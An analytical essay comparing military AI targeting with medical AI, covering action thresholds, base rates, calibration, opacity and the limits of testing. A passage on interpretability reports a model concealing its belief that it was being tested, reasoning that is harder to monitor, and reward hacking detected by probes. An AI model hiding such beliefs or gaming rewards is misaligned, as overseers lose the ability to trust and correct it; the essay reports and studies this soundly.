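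A gun that defends a ship against missiles doesn't fit, because waiting is too dangerous. Software that suggests a bridge for a target list doesn't fit either, if planners check the bridge against fresh evidence before the attack. Some medical software does fit. If a program cleared mammograms without any radiologist looking at them, a woman whose tumour it missed might not be checked again until her next screening or until she felt a lump. Having a radiologist read the image as well would be a small burden by comparison.

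If an army has correctly identified someone as a lawful target, and nothing it could learn later would change its decision, the fact that a killing cannot be undone is not an objection to killing that person. People who believe that a machine should never choose whom to kill, even when it chooses correctly, therefore need a different argument.

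## How sure must a system be before it acts?

Doctors and commanders can't gather evidence forever, so they usually have to decide whether to act while they could still be wrong. The action threshold is the probability of being right above which acting is justified. It depends on how bad it would be to act wrongly compared with holding back wrongly.

### Deriving the threshold

Suppose the evidence gives a probability *p* that a condition is present. The condition might be a tumour, or the fact that a man in the street is a combatant. Acting when the condition is absent (a false positive) costs A, and holding back when it is present (a false negative) costs B. A correct decision costs nothing. On average:

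cost of acting = (1 − p) × A

cost of not acting = p × B

Acting is the better choice when it costs less, which happens when:

p > A ÷ (A + B)

The right-hand side is the action threshold. Only the ratio of A to B matters, so nobody has to assign an absolute value to either mistake. If the two mistakes are equally bad, the threshold is 50%.

If a program recommends needless tests after a mammogram, the woman goes through some worry and perhaps a biopsy, but if it misses a cancer, she may die. If missing the cancer is 50 times worse, the program should recommend tests whenever the chance of cancer is above 1 ÷ (1 + 50), or about 2%, even if 49 of every 50 women it refers turn out to be healthy.

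If killing a civilian is 9 times worse than letting a combatant go, the threshold for striking a man who may be a combatant is 9 ÷ (9 + 1), or 90%. If it is 99 times worse, the threshold is 99%.

Someone can therefore accept a 2% threshold in a clinic and demand 99% for a strike without treating war as a special case. Dombrovszki's charge of bias doesn't apply to this difference, because the same rule produces both figures. That rule also gives some weapons a low threshold and some medical decisions a high one. If letting a missile hit a ship is ten times worse than shooting down a friendly aircraft, the ship's gun should fire at anything with more than about a 9% chance of being a missile. A surgeon would have to be almost certain of cancer before removing a breast based on a scan alone, because a needless operation is a serious harm and a biopsy could settle the question within days.

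B is the harm of not acting now, which may be much smaller than the harm of never acting, so the threshold is highest for strikes that could easily wait. Suppose an army could watch a suspect for another day and learn for certain who he is, but with a one-in-ten chance of losing him for good. If A is 99 and B was 1, B falls to 0.1, and the threshold for striking tonight rises from 99% to 99.9%.

### When nearly everyone is a civilian

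Software can do well in tests and still fall far short of the threshold, because the chance that a marked person is a combatant depends partly on the base rate, the share of combatants in the population.

In a population of one million that includes 1,000 combatants, a program with 90% sensitivity and 99% specificity would correctly mark 900 combatants. It would also wrongly mark 1% of the 999,000 civilians, or 9,990 people. Only about 8% of the 10,890 people on its list would be combatants.

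The program clears 99% of civilians, yet about eleven out of twelve people on its list are civilians. An officer might mistake the 99% for the chance that a marked man is a fighter. If the army attacked everyone on the list, it would be treating a civilian's death as less than a tenth as bad as letting a combatant go.

The same program would do much better at an enemy base where 500 of the 1,000 people present were combatants. It would mark 450 of them and about 5 civilians, so 99% of its marks would be correct. A test result from one place is therefore weak evidence of how far to trust the program in another.

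A figure of 8% would justify a medical referral because it is well above the 2% threshold. Screening programmes routinely recall more healthy women than women with cancer. The specificity of AI-supported screening in the Swedish trial implies that doctors recalled roughly 750 women without cancer, out of about 50,000 screened. That is more than twice the number of cancers they found. These false alarms did limited harm because more tests followed.

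An army could also use a second test. Suppose it checks everyone on its list by a method that is just as accurate and completely independent of the first, then does the same again with a third:

| Tests passed | Combatants still marked | Civilians still marked | Share who are combatants |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | 900 | 9,990 | 8% |
| Two | 810 | 100 | 89% |
| Three | 729 | 1 | 99.9% |

Two independent tests nearly reach the 90% threshold, and three exceed the 99% threshold, though the army then misses 271 of the 1,000 combatants. These figures assume the tests are independent, but checks that rely on the same file aren't independent. The first test also flags the civilians who most resemble combatants, so a similar second test will clear fewer of them than the table suggests.

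To reach 90% certainty with a single test, the program could wrongly mark no more than about one civilian in 10,000. For 99% certainty, the limit would be about one in 110,000.

A high threshold limits the risk of each strike but not the total harm. If an army makes 100 strikes and is 99% sure of each target, there is a 63% chance that at least one of the targets is a civilian. If it makes 10,000 such strikes, it should expect about 100 of the targets to be civilians. Software that produces targets faster can therefore lead to more civilian deaths even if it is no less accurate than the analysts it replaces.

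### The presumption of civilian status

Article 50(1) of Additional Protocol I requires an attacker who doubts whether a person is a civilian to treat that person as one. Read literally, this rule would require 100% certainty before an attack, and there is nearly always some doubt.

States have not read it that way. According to *Uncertainty in the Law of Targeting* (Schmitt and Schauss, 2019), the diplomats who drafted the protocol in the 1970s did not settle how much doubt the rule requires. They rejected an Australian proposal to presume that a person was a civilian until his status was "otherwise established". They also rejected a Belgian and British proposal to end the presumption once there were reasonable grounds to think he was about to commit a hostile act. Britain's military manual now applies the rule only in cases of "substantial doubt" and adds that it does not override a commander's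 duty to protect his troops.

Schmitt, a professor of international law, also cites the Galić case in Articles of War's *2023 DoD Manual Revision* (2023). In that case, an international tribunal held in 2003 that attackers may not target someone unless it is reasonable, given what they know, to believe that he is a combatant. This limit is hard to express as a percentage of certainty.

The United States, which has not joined the protocol, long resisted the presumption. In its 2015 Law of War Manual, the Pentagon denied that customary law contained one. According to *The Department of Defense Updates the Law of War Manual* (2024), the Pentagon objected that a presumption might demand more certainty than war allows and encourage fighters to hide among civilians. It reversed its position in July 2023, and commanders must now presume that a person is protected from attack unless the available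 information indicates otherwise.

The revised manual still lets them attack "even if they have some doubt", as long as they act in good faith and take feasible precautions to verify the target. It sets no "fixed standard of evidence or proof". What is reasonable depends on the time available, the risk to civilians from a mistake, the risk to friendly forces and the expected military advantage. A commander who weighs these factors is estimating something like A and B without numbers.

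The manual does rule out mere speculation. A commander may not attack someone just because he is a man of military age. The base-rate example shows why this is sensible. If all 1,000 combatants are among the population's 250,000 men of military age, knowing that someone is such a man raises the probability that he is a combatant only from 0.1% to 0.4%.

US forces have sometimes adopted stricter standards as policy. According to Schmitt and Schauss, soldiers in Afghanistan and Iraq needed "reasonable certainty" that a target was legitimate, while a 2013 policy required "near certainty" for counterterrorism strikes away from active battlefields. The difference fits the formula, since holding fire usually carries less risk where no battle is under way.

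Some critics of the 2023 change feared that talk of a presumption would make American troops too cautious, while others complained that the manual still required only "feasible precautions" rather than all feasible precautions. What happens in practice may matter more than either point. Human Rights Watch's *US Defense Secretary's Media Remarks on Rules of Engagement* (2026) accuses Hegseth of deliberately weakening the safeguards behind such rules, partly by removing senior military lawyers and abolishing teams meant to limit civilian harm.

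A flexible standard is also difficult to build into software. An officer can decide in good faith without assigning a number to her doubt, but someone has to choose a cut-off for a program that flags everyone with a high enough risk score. A fixed cut-off can't follow the law's case-by-case approach, because it doesn't change with the urgency or the risk to troops. But if officers can change the cut-off, they can lower it whenever they run short of targets.

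### Does a valuable target justify more doubt?

Schmitt and Schauss think that an attacker may accept more uncertainty when a target is more valuable. They express this as an inequality. For an attack on a person, and with the symbols changed to match those above, it comes to:

p × N × B > (1 − p) × A

Here B is the value of the military effect the attacker wants, and N measures how far killing the target would achieve it. If killing him is certain to achieve it, N is 1 and the inequality gives the action threshold, A ÷ (A + B).

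Suppose again that killing a civilian is 9 times worse than letting an ordinary fighter go, so the threshold for attacking an ordinary fighter is 90%. If stopping an insurgent leader is worth ten times as much as stopping an ordinary fighter, the threshold for attacking the leader falls to 9 ÷ 19, or 47%. The army could then attack a man who was more likely to be a civilian than to be the leader. If the group would quickly replace the leader, killing him might achieve only a fifth of that benefit (N = 0.2), and the threshold would rise to 82%.

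Haque (2012), in *Killing in the Fog of War*, considers results like 47% a fatal flaw in this kind of balancing. He argues that it leaves out the moral difference between killing someone and letting someone die, and would let soldiers intentionally kill people who are probably civilians. He therefore requires, at a minimum, that the soldier reasonably believe the target is a combatant, whatever the military advantage. Above this minimum, the certainty he requires depends on how much harm a mistake would do, with extra weight against killing. Except in rare cases, he would allow the targeted killing of someone who poses no immediate threat only if there is conclusive reason to believe that person is a combatant.

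Schmitt and Schauss illustrate Haque's view with three armed men. If the men pose no immediate threat, a soldier may attack only if she is reasonably convinced that they are insurgents, which is Haque's highest level of certainty. If they seem about to attack a similar number of people, she needs to be only reasonably confident of it. If they seem about to attack a much larger group, a reasonable belief is enough.

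*Deontological Distinction in War* (2019) replies that a test based on beliefs causes conceptual and practical problems. It proposes a minimum of "preponderance of the evidence", meaning that the target is more likely than not to be a combatant. It also objects that Haque double-counts the difference between killing and letting die, first in the minimum and again above it. The paper's proposed minimum would forbid the 47% strike but might allow one at 51%, even though there would still be a 49% chance that the man asleep at home was not a combatant.

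Haque's minimum is useful because the person who estimates B often has a reason to exaggerate it. A commander who wants to attack can describe almost any suspect as vital to the enemy, and a higher B makes weaker evidence sufficient. Schmitt and Schauss's discounts for replaceable leaders and uncertain effects are a partial remedy, but the same commander may estimate those too. It would be safer to set the values before anyone knows who the suspects will be. The makers of the autonomous eye test similarly fixed its pass mark before the trial.

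### Putting lives on one scale

A common objection to the formula is that nobody can measure a civilian's life and a military advantage in the same units. Some diplomats who negotiated the protocol made the same objection to proportionality, and Schmitt and Schauss accept that no one can express the value of an attack mathematically. They offer their inequality as a way of thinking and warn against applying it mechanically.

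But anyone who decides to act under uncertainty makes such a comparison, even if they never write it down. Lazar (2017), in *Risky Killing*, imagines a demolition worker who blows up a building for profit, although she thinks there is an 80% chance that somebody is inside. Her choice implies that she values avoiding an innocent person's death at no more than 1.25 times the profit. If the chance were 1%, she could value it at up to 100 times the profit and still make the same choice.

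The same reasoning applies to a strike. If a commander attacks whenever he is 80% sure, he treats killing a civilian as at most four times worse than letting a combatant go. Even if he sincerely denies this, the people he attacks face the same risk. If software selects the targets, anyone who knows the cut-off and what the scores mean can calculate the ratio and ask the army to defend it.

Lazar's argument also suggests that a fixed value for A is too simple. He thinks killing an innocent person is a graver wrong the more likely the killer thought it was that the victim was innocent, and that the wrong grows faster as that likelihood rises. Going from a 50% to a 60% chance of innocence would then add more to the wrong than going from 10% to 20%. If he is right, A is larger for doubtful strikes than for well-supported ones, and a threshold based on a constant A will allow too many doubtful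 strikes.

*In dubious battle* (Lazar, 2018) favors a calculation over a fixed standard. It rejects borrowing "beyond a reasonable doubt" from the criminal courts, and argues that people who believe in strict duties can fit them into decision theory, the formal study of choice under uncertainty.

Someone who thinks no military advantage could ever outweigh killing a civilian would have to make A infinite. The threshold is then 100%, and since no identification is perfectly certain, every attack is wrong. A pacifist can consistently hold this position. Everyone else has to accept some risk of killing a civilian, and the disagreement is about how much.

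### When 90% does not mean 90%

The formula requires a real probability, but the score a program displays may not be one. If a program is well calibrated, nine out of ten people it scores at 90% are combatants. Neural networks are often poorly calibrated because their scores are too high. If only 80% of the people scored at 95% are combatants, a commander with a 90% threshold will approve strikes that don't meet his own standard.

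Training data can make the problem much worse. Because combatants are rare, engineers may train a program on equal numbers of combatants and civilians so that it has enough examples of combatants. A score of 90% then means that the evidence is nine times as common among combatants as among civilians. In the population of one million, there are 999 civilians for every combatant, so the true odds that a man with that score is a combatant are 9 to 999, or less than 1%. Engineers can correct for this if they know the base rate, but an army rarely knows how many combatants live in a city.

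Checking a system's calibration requires comparing its scores with what turned out to be true in many cases. Hospitals can do this using biopsy results and later diagnoses. An army that bombs a house may never learn who was inside, and it may not investigate thoroughly. The journalists Azmat Khan and Anand Gopal investigated more than 100 coalition airstrikes in northern Iraq from 2016 and 2017, before Maven was used in combat. According to Just Security, they found that one in five had killed civilians, more than 31 times the rate the coalition acknowledged. An army that calibrated software against its own records of such strikes would greatly overestimate the software's reliability.

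Calibration can also fail when conditions change. In *Designing Lawful Military AI*, Assaad and Dorsey (2025) think it is almost impossible to assemble a dataset that captures every aspect of a battlefield. If fighters stop using phones, or a bombardment forces thousands of families to move, patterns that once distinguished combatants may start to describe civilians, though the scores may look as precise as before.

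A commander therefore can't meet her legal duty just by checking that a score is above the cut-off. *The overlooked importance of intelligence analysis in IHL* argues that a reasonable decision depends on a fair evaluation of the sources, data and methods behind an intelligence assessment. For a risk score, that would include asking how often people with similar scores turned out to be civilians, and how this was determined.

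### Civilian deaths that the law accepts

The law of proportionality lets a commander attack even if she expects to kill some bystanders, so it may seem odd to require 99% certainty that the target himself is not a civilian.

The formula can include bystanders. If D is the expected harm to them, an attack costs (1 − p) × A + D, and the threshold becomes:

p > (A + D) ÷ (A + B)

The threshold for striking the insurgent leader was 47%. If the strike would also certainly kill one bystander, and that death counts as much as killing a civilian by mistake, the threshold rises to 18 ÷ 19, or 95%. For an ordinary fighter it would be over 100%, so the strike could never be justified. A commander who is going to kill a bystander needs to be surer that the attack will achieve something, so accepting some civilian deaths is no reason to be less careful about identification.

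The law differs somewhat from this. It deals with identification and proportionality under separate rules, and it forbids only "excessive" harm to bystanders, which leaves commanders a lot of room for judgment. Many people also think that killing a civilian mistaken for a fighter is worse than killing one as a side effect of an attack. If they are right, the two deaths should not count equally.

The law lets soldiers on both sides kill some innocent people, even in an unjust war, partly because soldiers act under duress and often can't tell whether their cause is just or who has a right not to be harmed. In *Handle With Care*, Eggert (2022) argues that these reasons cannot justify killings by autonomous weapons, because machines do not fight under duress, and that obeying the present law is too low a standard for such weapons.

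Eggert's argument is persuasive where the law makes allowance for a soldier's fear. A machine has no life to lose by waiting for better evidence, so there is less reason to let it shoot on uncertain evidence, unless it is protecting people. The argument is weaker where the law makes allowance for ignorance, because the commander who launches an autonomous weapon may know no more than a soldier would about who is in the building or whether the war is just.

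## Is opacity worse when the decision is to kill?

An officer who can't tell why a program marked a man as a combatant has to rely on the program's track record. Doctors have long relied on track records too, when using some treatments without knowing why they work. In 2019 the philosopher Alex John London argued that doctors are often right to do this, and that rejecting an accurate medical AI because nobody can explain it may lead to more deaths. If his argument also holds in war, opacity alone is a weak objection to AI targeting.

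### Accuracy before explanation

London says that people who demand explanations have in mind experts like the structural engineer, who can explain why a bridge will stand because she knows the loads, the materials and how they affect each other. Doctors seldom have such complete knowledge. They prescribed aspirin for pain for nearly a century without understanding how it worked, and they have used lithium to stabilise mood for half a century although its mechanism remains uncertain.

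Convincing explanations have also misled doctors. Surgeons long preferred radical mastectomy because they believed removing more tissue would make the cancer less likely to return, until clinical trials proved them wrong. In another trial, researchers gave large doses of beta-carotene and a form of vitamin A to people at high risk of lung cancer, hoping to protect them. They stopped early, after the people taking the supplements developed cancer and died at higher rates than the other participants.

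London concludes that careful testing should count for more than explanation where causes are poorly understood. If an opaque program finds 900 of every 1,000 tumours and a program with readable rules finds 850, a hospital that chooses the readable one will miss 50 more in every 1,000. London calls a blanket preference for simpler models a "lethal prejudice" unless some other benefit makes up for such losses.

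He attaches strict conditions to this. A hospital should use an opaque system only for the specific task researchers have tested it on. Researchers should compare the system with existing care in a trial that measures outcomes important to patients, and keep checking it afterwards.

A well-known case about pneumonia seems to count against him. The computer scientist Rich Caruana and his colleagues found that a neural network predicted deaths from pneumonia more accurately than other models, but ranked patients with asthma as less likely to die than average. Hospitals usually sent these patients straight to intensive care, which kept more of them alive. A hospital that used the ranking to decide whom to send home could have killed some patients with asthma. Caruana's team preferred a less accurate model whose weights they could read and correct.

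London answers that the network's prediction was right for patients who receive the usual care, and that the mistake would be to use it for a different decision. That is true, but someone has to notice that the decisions differ, and a readable model makes this easier.

Overall accuracy can hide other failures. A program that is right for 97% of patients in a group that makes up nine-tenths of the total, and for 77% of everyone else, is still 95% accurate overall. London recommends testing on varied data, but this works only for the groups that somebody thought to test. Other ethicists object that an accurate system may do little good if doctors ignore or misapply its output because they can't interpret it. *On the practical, ethical, and legal necessity of clinical Artificial Intelligence explainability*, a 2025 review of the arguments, finds a compelling case against opaque medical systems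 that act autonomously, but not against every medical AI that lacks an explanation.

### Reasons about this man, now

An attacker has a legal duty to do what is feasible to verify each target and to weigh the expected harm to civilians. Suppose a program is right about 95% of the people it marks, and an officer orders a strike on one of them for that reason alone. She knows almost nothing about the man himself. The program may have marked him because his brother, a fighter, borrowed his phone in March. If she knew that the mark depended on phone contacts, she could find out who had been using the phone, but with only a score she doesn't know what to check.

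Someone who agrees with London might fairly reply that reasons don't by themselves make a 95% probability any higher, and that even an eyewitness is only as reliable as the record of similar witnesses. But the officer usually has other evidence too, and she can't combine it with the score properly unless she knows what evidence the score already includes.

Suppose 1% of the men in a district are fighters, and the program marks fighters 100 times as often as civilians. A marked man then has about a 50% chance of being a fighter. The officer also has a report that he visited a known fighter's house, and such visits are ten times as common among fighters. If the report is independent evidence, the odds become:

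(1 ÷ 99) × 100 × 10 ≈ 10 to 1

That is a probability of about 91%. But if the program already took the visit into account, she is counting the same evidence twice, and the probability is still about 50%. A reliable list of the evidence the program used would let her avoid this without understanding the network's weights. The FDA wants doctors to see similar information about inputs when they review a recommendation.

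A score also leaves out much of what she needs to judge proportionality. A man who guards a warehouse and a man who plans bombings may have the same score, but a strike that would also kill a neighbour might be lawful only if the target is the planner.

William Boothby, a retired Royal Air Force lawyer, warns in the Lieber Institute's *AI, the Box, and the Black* (2026) that a system may give the right answers in tests for the wrong reasons, and that the same logic may later produce disastrous results. For example, if most of the rocket trucks in a training set were on dirt roads, a network might learn to associate dirt roads with rocket trucks. It would do well on more pictures from the same source but badly in a farming district, where dirt roads are common. Boothby asks whether an attack process that nobody can explain can count as discriminating. He leaves the question open but expects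 states to treat trust as a matter of degree and to demand more of it for more dangerous uses.

The law does not require an officer to understand every tool she uses. If an opaque program picks out one rooftop from hours of drone footage, and an analyst then watches a man there fire a mortar, the army has a good reason to attack him that doesn't depend on the program. Opacity matters much more when the program's output is the main evidence against someone.

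Boothby thinks commanders may assume that a system issued by their state is lawful to use within its stated limits. That seems reasonable for the decision to use the system. But the state reviews the system before anyone knows whom it will select, so the review can't verify any particular target.

### When prediction is enough

In *The Black Box, Unlocked* (2020), a report for the UN Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR), Arthur Holland Michel wants military AI to do what people expect "for intelligible reasons". He distinguishes a machine's technical reliability from its predictability in use. A drone that maps tunnels may work very reliably, but its operators don't know what it will find underground, so they can't know exactly what it will do. UNIDIR's *AI in the Military Domain* (2025) still lists the "black box" nature of AI among the technological risks of military use.

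The philosopher Nathan Wood replies that this is equally true of soldiers in a tunnel. His *Explainable AI in the military domain* (2024) argues that operators mainly need to know how a machine will behave in a given situation, and that the need for an explanation depends on the machine and its role. A missile that homes in on radar signals may contain no AI, and a crew can use it responsibly if they know when it works and when it doesn't. Software that flies a fighter jet in a dogfight may be thoroughly opaque, but it is unlikely to mistake a civilian for an enemy fighter there.

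Wood also doubts that explanations help much during combat. If a weapon operates without supervision, nobody is there to read them. If a person supervises it, a short explanation may omit the factor causing an error, while a full one may take too long to read. An army might also think that explanations allow it to cut back on training. Wood considers them most useful to the engineers who build and repair the system.

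He recommends that users train for a long time with one particular machine, as a handler does with a combat dog. The handler can't read the dog's mind, but may predict its behaviour better than an animal psychologist could.

The comparison is persuasive when the operator can see the machine's mistakes. A handler knows at once when a dog attacks the wrong man, but an intelligence analyst may never learn whether the people on a list were fighters, so years of experience may teach her only what the program tends to recommend. Wood also assumes that armies act in good faith and set their systems to avoid false positives, even if that means missing more real targets. That assumption fails for an army that lowers its cut-off to get more names.

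Engineers can sometimes measure how predictable an opaque system is without looking inside it. *Bounding the Black Box* (Levy and Perl, 2026) proposes that an authority first set an acceptable failure rate and the range of inputs it covers. Testers then make many small random changes to sample inputs and use the system's confidence scores to estimate how often such changes would cause an error. Researchers could calculate the exact answer for small aircraft collision-avoidance networks, and the estimates were within 1% of it.

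This supports London's view that people can have evidence of reliability without an explanation. However, the method covers only accidental variation in the inputs. An enemy would look for changes that fool the system, and the method doesn't show whether an army could prove high accuracy under those conditions.

### How explanations can mislead

Nobody can tell from a neural network's weights why it produced a particular output, so engineers usually need a separate procedure to explain the output afterwards. An article in Lawfare describes two common forms of explanation, a list of the factors that influenced a result and a picture that highlights the important parts of the raw data. It argues that these explanations can help users and reviewers judge how reliable a system will be.

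A highlighted picture of this kind is called a saliency map. To make one, an engineer runs an image through the network and notes the score for a label such as "rifle". She then calculates how much that score would change if each pixel became slightly brighter or darker:

importance of a pixel = size of the change in the score ÷ size of the change in the pixel

The pixels with the largest values appear in bright colours. Another method is to cover one patch of the image at a time and see how far the score falls.

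Either method may show which part of an image the network relied on without showing how the network interpreted it. If the bright area covers a man's hands, an officer still doesn't know whether the network has misclassified a shovel as a rifle. Wood describes an example from the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin in which one map explains why a photograph of a dog might show a Siberian husky, and another explains why the same photograph might show a flute. Someone who saw only the husky map might find it reassuring, even though the map for the absurd answer looks almost identical.

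Lists of the factors behind a score can also be misleading. Suppose a program gives a high score to anyone who has often changed phones or often moved house, and a man has done both. A simple tool might remove one fact at a time and recalculate his score. The score would stay high each time, so the tool would report that neither fact mattered. Better tools test combinations of facts, but the number of combinations grows quickly with the number of facts.

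A language model can instead write its reasons in ordinary English. It does this by repeatedly choosing a likely next word, which doesn't guarantee that the reasons match the calculation behind the recommendation. A match is even harder to ensure if the model is explaining the output of a different program. Wood and colleagues report that Palantir advertises a plain-English interface for MetaConstellation, its platform for analysing data from satellites and other sensors, where users can ask for clarification of the outputs. Such an interface could help an analyst find the underlying evidence, but a fluent answer is easy to mistake for a correct one, so she should still check that evidence herself.

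### Looking inside the model

Interpretability researchers study a network's internal activity directly. Anthropic's team long aimed to break its models down into understandable parts and describe how those parts work together. Lindsey (2026) explains in *Interpretability team priorities update* that the team has shifted towards work that can help with safety now or within about 18 months. Google DeepMind's team described a similar change a year earlier in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*.

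One reason for the shift at Anthropic is that a model's written reasoning may be becoming a less reliable guide to its behaviour. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's.

Researchers have had more success translating a model's internal activity into words than explaining whole networks. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that uses two copies of the model under study. One copy turns a list of numbers from inside the model into a written description, and the other tries to recover the numbers from the description alone. The pair is rewarded in training when the recovered numbers are close to the originals,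 so the description has to contain useful information.

During an audit of Claude Opus 4.6, this method revealed cases where the model believed it was being tested but did not say so. The researchers confirmed their findings by other methods. They note that the training does not explicitly reward descriptions for being faithful, so a description could help recover the numbers and still be partly wrong. Anthropic now uses tools of this kind in its monitoring, but Lindsey's team does not consider them reliable enough to be a main safeguard.

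Researchers outside Anthropic have had success with a narrower task, detecting when a model is reward hacking, which means getting a high score by cheating instead of doing the work properly. Goodfire's *Models know when they're reward hacking* (2026) reports a clear internal signal when this happens. The researchers trained probes, small programs that read a model's internal activity, to detect the signal as it occurs. Goodfire sells interpretability tools, so it has a commercial interest in the result.

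A similar probe might reveal that a targeting model was relying on a man's religion or was much less certain than its score implied. That would help an army's engineers, but the probe could not establish that the man was a fighter, because a model can represent a false claim as clearly as a true one. Many targeting systems also use other kinds of network to analyse images or phone records, and researchers would have to develop and test such tools for those networks separately.

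### People are opaque too

London points out that a doctor's judgement also comes from a neural network nobody can read, her brain. Two equally qualified doctors may disagree about the same patient without being able to say exactly why. Wood makes the same point about soldiers. It may therefore seem inconsistent for armies to reject machines for being opaque when they accept people who are too.

People can at least give reasons for their decisions, but these reasons are often wrong. In a 2005 experiment, the psychologists Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and their colleagues asked volunteers to choose the more attractive of two photographed faces. The researchers sometimes secretly handed volunteers the photograph they had rejected and asked why they had chosen it. Most volunteers didn't notice the switch, and many gave reasons for preferring the face they had rejected.

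In 1988 the crew of the American warship USS Vincennes mistook an Iranian airliner for a fighter jet and shot it down, killing all 290 people on board. Crew members reported that it was descending towards them, although the ship's own data showed it climbing. Wood attributes the disaster to poor cooperation between people and their equipment, and doubts that more explainable software would have prevented it.

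Questioning people is still useful. An investigator can compare a soldier's account with recordings and other witnesses, and the soldier may mention something nobody thought to ask about, such as a child at a window. Boothby argues that commanders can identify, understand and learn from human errors, but may not find out in time, or at all, what went wrong inside an AI. People also know roughly what to expect from a frightened or exhausted soldier, while a network that could confuse a dog with a flute may fail in ways its supervisor wouldn't think to look for.

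Engineers can run software on the same case a thousand times, changing one fact each time to see when the answer changes, which nobody can do with a person. This could expose a bias that an analyst would deny having, but only if the army keeps the original data and the exact version of the program.

Training is less clearly a human advantage. An army can retrain an analyst who makes a mistake, and engineers can correct a program and install the new version everywhere at once. A new fault can spread just as quickly, though, while one analyst's bad habit may affect only her own work. The threat of punishment gives an analyst, unlike software, a reason to be careful, but it may also give her a reason to hide her mistakes.

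Armies don't have to trust people's unexplained judgements in every situation. If an analyst asked for a strike on a sleeping man and could only say she had a strong feeling about him, her commander should refuse, even if her feelings had usually been right. He should refuse for the same reason if all she had was a high score from an opaque program. But a commander whose ship is seconds from being hit by a missile can reasonably let a trained gunner or a well-tested machine fire without first explaining why.

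## Can an AI weapon be tested as thoroughly as a medical device or an aircraft?

An army can put a weapon through as many trials as a company gives a medical device, and probably more if the weapon is a cheap drone. Making those trials resemble the next battle is much harder, which matters if a commander is going to rely on the weapon because of its test record.

### What a clean record proves

Suppose a machine has the same probability *p* of failing in every trial, and no trial affects another. The chance that it gets through *n* trials without failing is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting that chance at 5% gives the highest failure rate that is still plausible after a clean record:

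(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ 3 ÷ n

After 300 trials without a failure, testers can be 95% confident that the machine fails less than 1% of the time. If it fails once in n trials, the upper limit on its failure rate is about 4.7 ÷ n, so they need about 470 trials to support the same claim.

The makers of the autonomous eye test could test it on only 900 people because they claimed only that it catches about 85% of cases. The makers of a targeting program would have to prove a stronger claim. If one person in a thousand is a combatant, and 99% of the people the program marks as combatants must be combatants, it can wrongly mark no more than about one civilian in 110,000. To show that it meets this limit, testers would have to run it on 330,000 civilians without a single wrong mark. They could do this with stored data, provided they know that all 330,000 really are civilians.

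Aviation's limit of one catastrophic failure in a billion flight hours is far beyond any test. Supporting it would take three billion clean hours, or about 342,000 years for one aircraft. Two NASA researchers, Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, looked in 1993 for ways around the problem and found none that worked:

- **Testing many copies.** If a system has a one-in-a-billion chance of failing on a ten-hour mission, engineers running 10,000 copies would wait about 114 years, on average, to see one failure.
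- **Fixing faults and extrapolating.** Engineers can repair each fault they find and predict how fast the failure rate will fall. For one program, finding the last fault they needed to fix would take about 340,000 years.
- **Letting several programs vote.** Separate teams can write their own versions, so that one version's mistake is outvoted. But when the computer scientists Knight and Leveson ran 27 versions on a million test cases, the versions failed together far more often than independent programs would have.

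### Evidence from the design

Aviation therefore relies heavily on design evidence, such as the failure rates of parts and the written requirements behind the software. Johnson and Butler add in *Design for Validation* that designers have to plan for this from the start by keeping a system simple enough to analyse mathematically.

Levy and Perl write that no commercial aircraft is known to have crashed because of a failure in software certified under the DO-178 standard. The Boeing 737 MAX crashes do not contradict this, because the flight-control software involved, MCAS, did what its requirements called for, and the fault was in the requirements.

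A learned model has no explicit requirements like an aircraft's. Kroll and Berzins (2022), in *Understanding, Assessing, and Mitigating Safety Risks in Artificial Intelligence Systems*, explain that its specification is implicit in the training data and the training objective. An engineer can write a rule for when an aircraft's wing panels may rise, but not for which pixels show that a truck is civilian.

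Researchers have proved exact safety properties for a small neural network that gives collision-avoidance advice. Its inputs are quantities such as distance and speed, so the researchers could state precisely what it must never do. According to Levy and Perl, such proofs become impractical for networks with more than a few thousand neurons. Better proof methods might raise that limit, but proving that a network never marks a civilian as a combatant would still require defining "civilian" in terms of pixels or phone records.

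Testers of learned models therefore depend mainly on trials, and the 3 ÷ n rule holds only if the trials resemble the cases in which the machine will be used.

### Why battlefield trials are less informative

An enemy will try to fool a weapon, whereas a tumour doesn't disguise itself from a scanner. If a network misreads one picture in a million, testers using random pictures will probably never find that picture. An enemy who finds it can paint its pattern on all his trucks, and the network may then fail nearly every time. Kwik (2025), in *Iterative Assessment for Military Artificial Intelligence (AI) Systems*, points out that an attacker needs only one such weakness, while the defender has to know about a weakness to block it. In one strange example he cites, researchers laid a grey texture over a photograph of a cat, and image classifiers identified it as an elephant.

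Deception can endanger civilians even when the army notices it. If fighters start driving farm trucks, engineers may retrain the system to treat farm trucks as suspicious, which would put farmers at greater risk.

Conditions also change without anyone intending to deceive. Kwik imagines drones that mistake civilians for targets, but only when a pattern in the region's traditional clothing appears at a certain angle. In this example, the testers had included local clothing but still missed the fault.

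Missy Cummings, an engineer and former US Navy fighter pilot, sorts California's 2023 self-driving car crashes by cause in *What Self-driving Car Operations Can Teach Us about Incorporating AI into Weapons* (2026). In half, another vehicle hit the self-driving car from behind, possibly because the car had braked for an obstacle that didn't exist. In another third, the car coped badly with somebody's unexpected behaviour. The designers had anticipated only the kinds of failure behind the remaining 17%, and discovered the more common kinds on real streets, where nobody was trying to make the cars crash.

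Military developers often have few real examples to work with. In *Overview of Initiatives Suitable for Learning Assurance of AI-Based Military Products*, Airbus engineers de Cacqueray, Ribas de Amaral and Capdevila Llompart warn that an army may not tell its supplier exactly where and how it will use a system. The supplier may then train and test for the wrong conditions. It can make up for missing examples with computer-generated images, but if the simulator makes every tank engine look too hot, the network can learn to identify tanks by the excess heat and still do very well on simulated tests.

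Testing is also harder when the targets are people, because the labels used to check the program's answers can be less reliable. An expert can usually tell whether a photograph shows a tank, but a label identifying a man in a phone database as a fighter may be one analyst's opinion. A test based on such labels measures how often the program agrees with analysts. The eye trial also compared software with human judgement, but its expert graders had better images than the software did.

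After a strike, an army may not learn whether the system was right. Kwik cites research by Hathaway and Khan, who found that the US military put too few resources into collecting evidence after attacks. It mostly assessed whether the strike had achieved its military purpose. If an army overlooks nine out of ten mistakes, a weapon that is wrong 10% of the time will appear wrong only 1% of the time.

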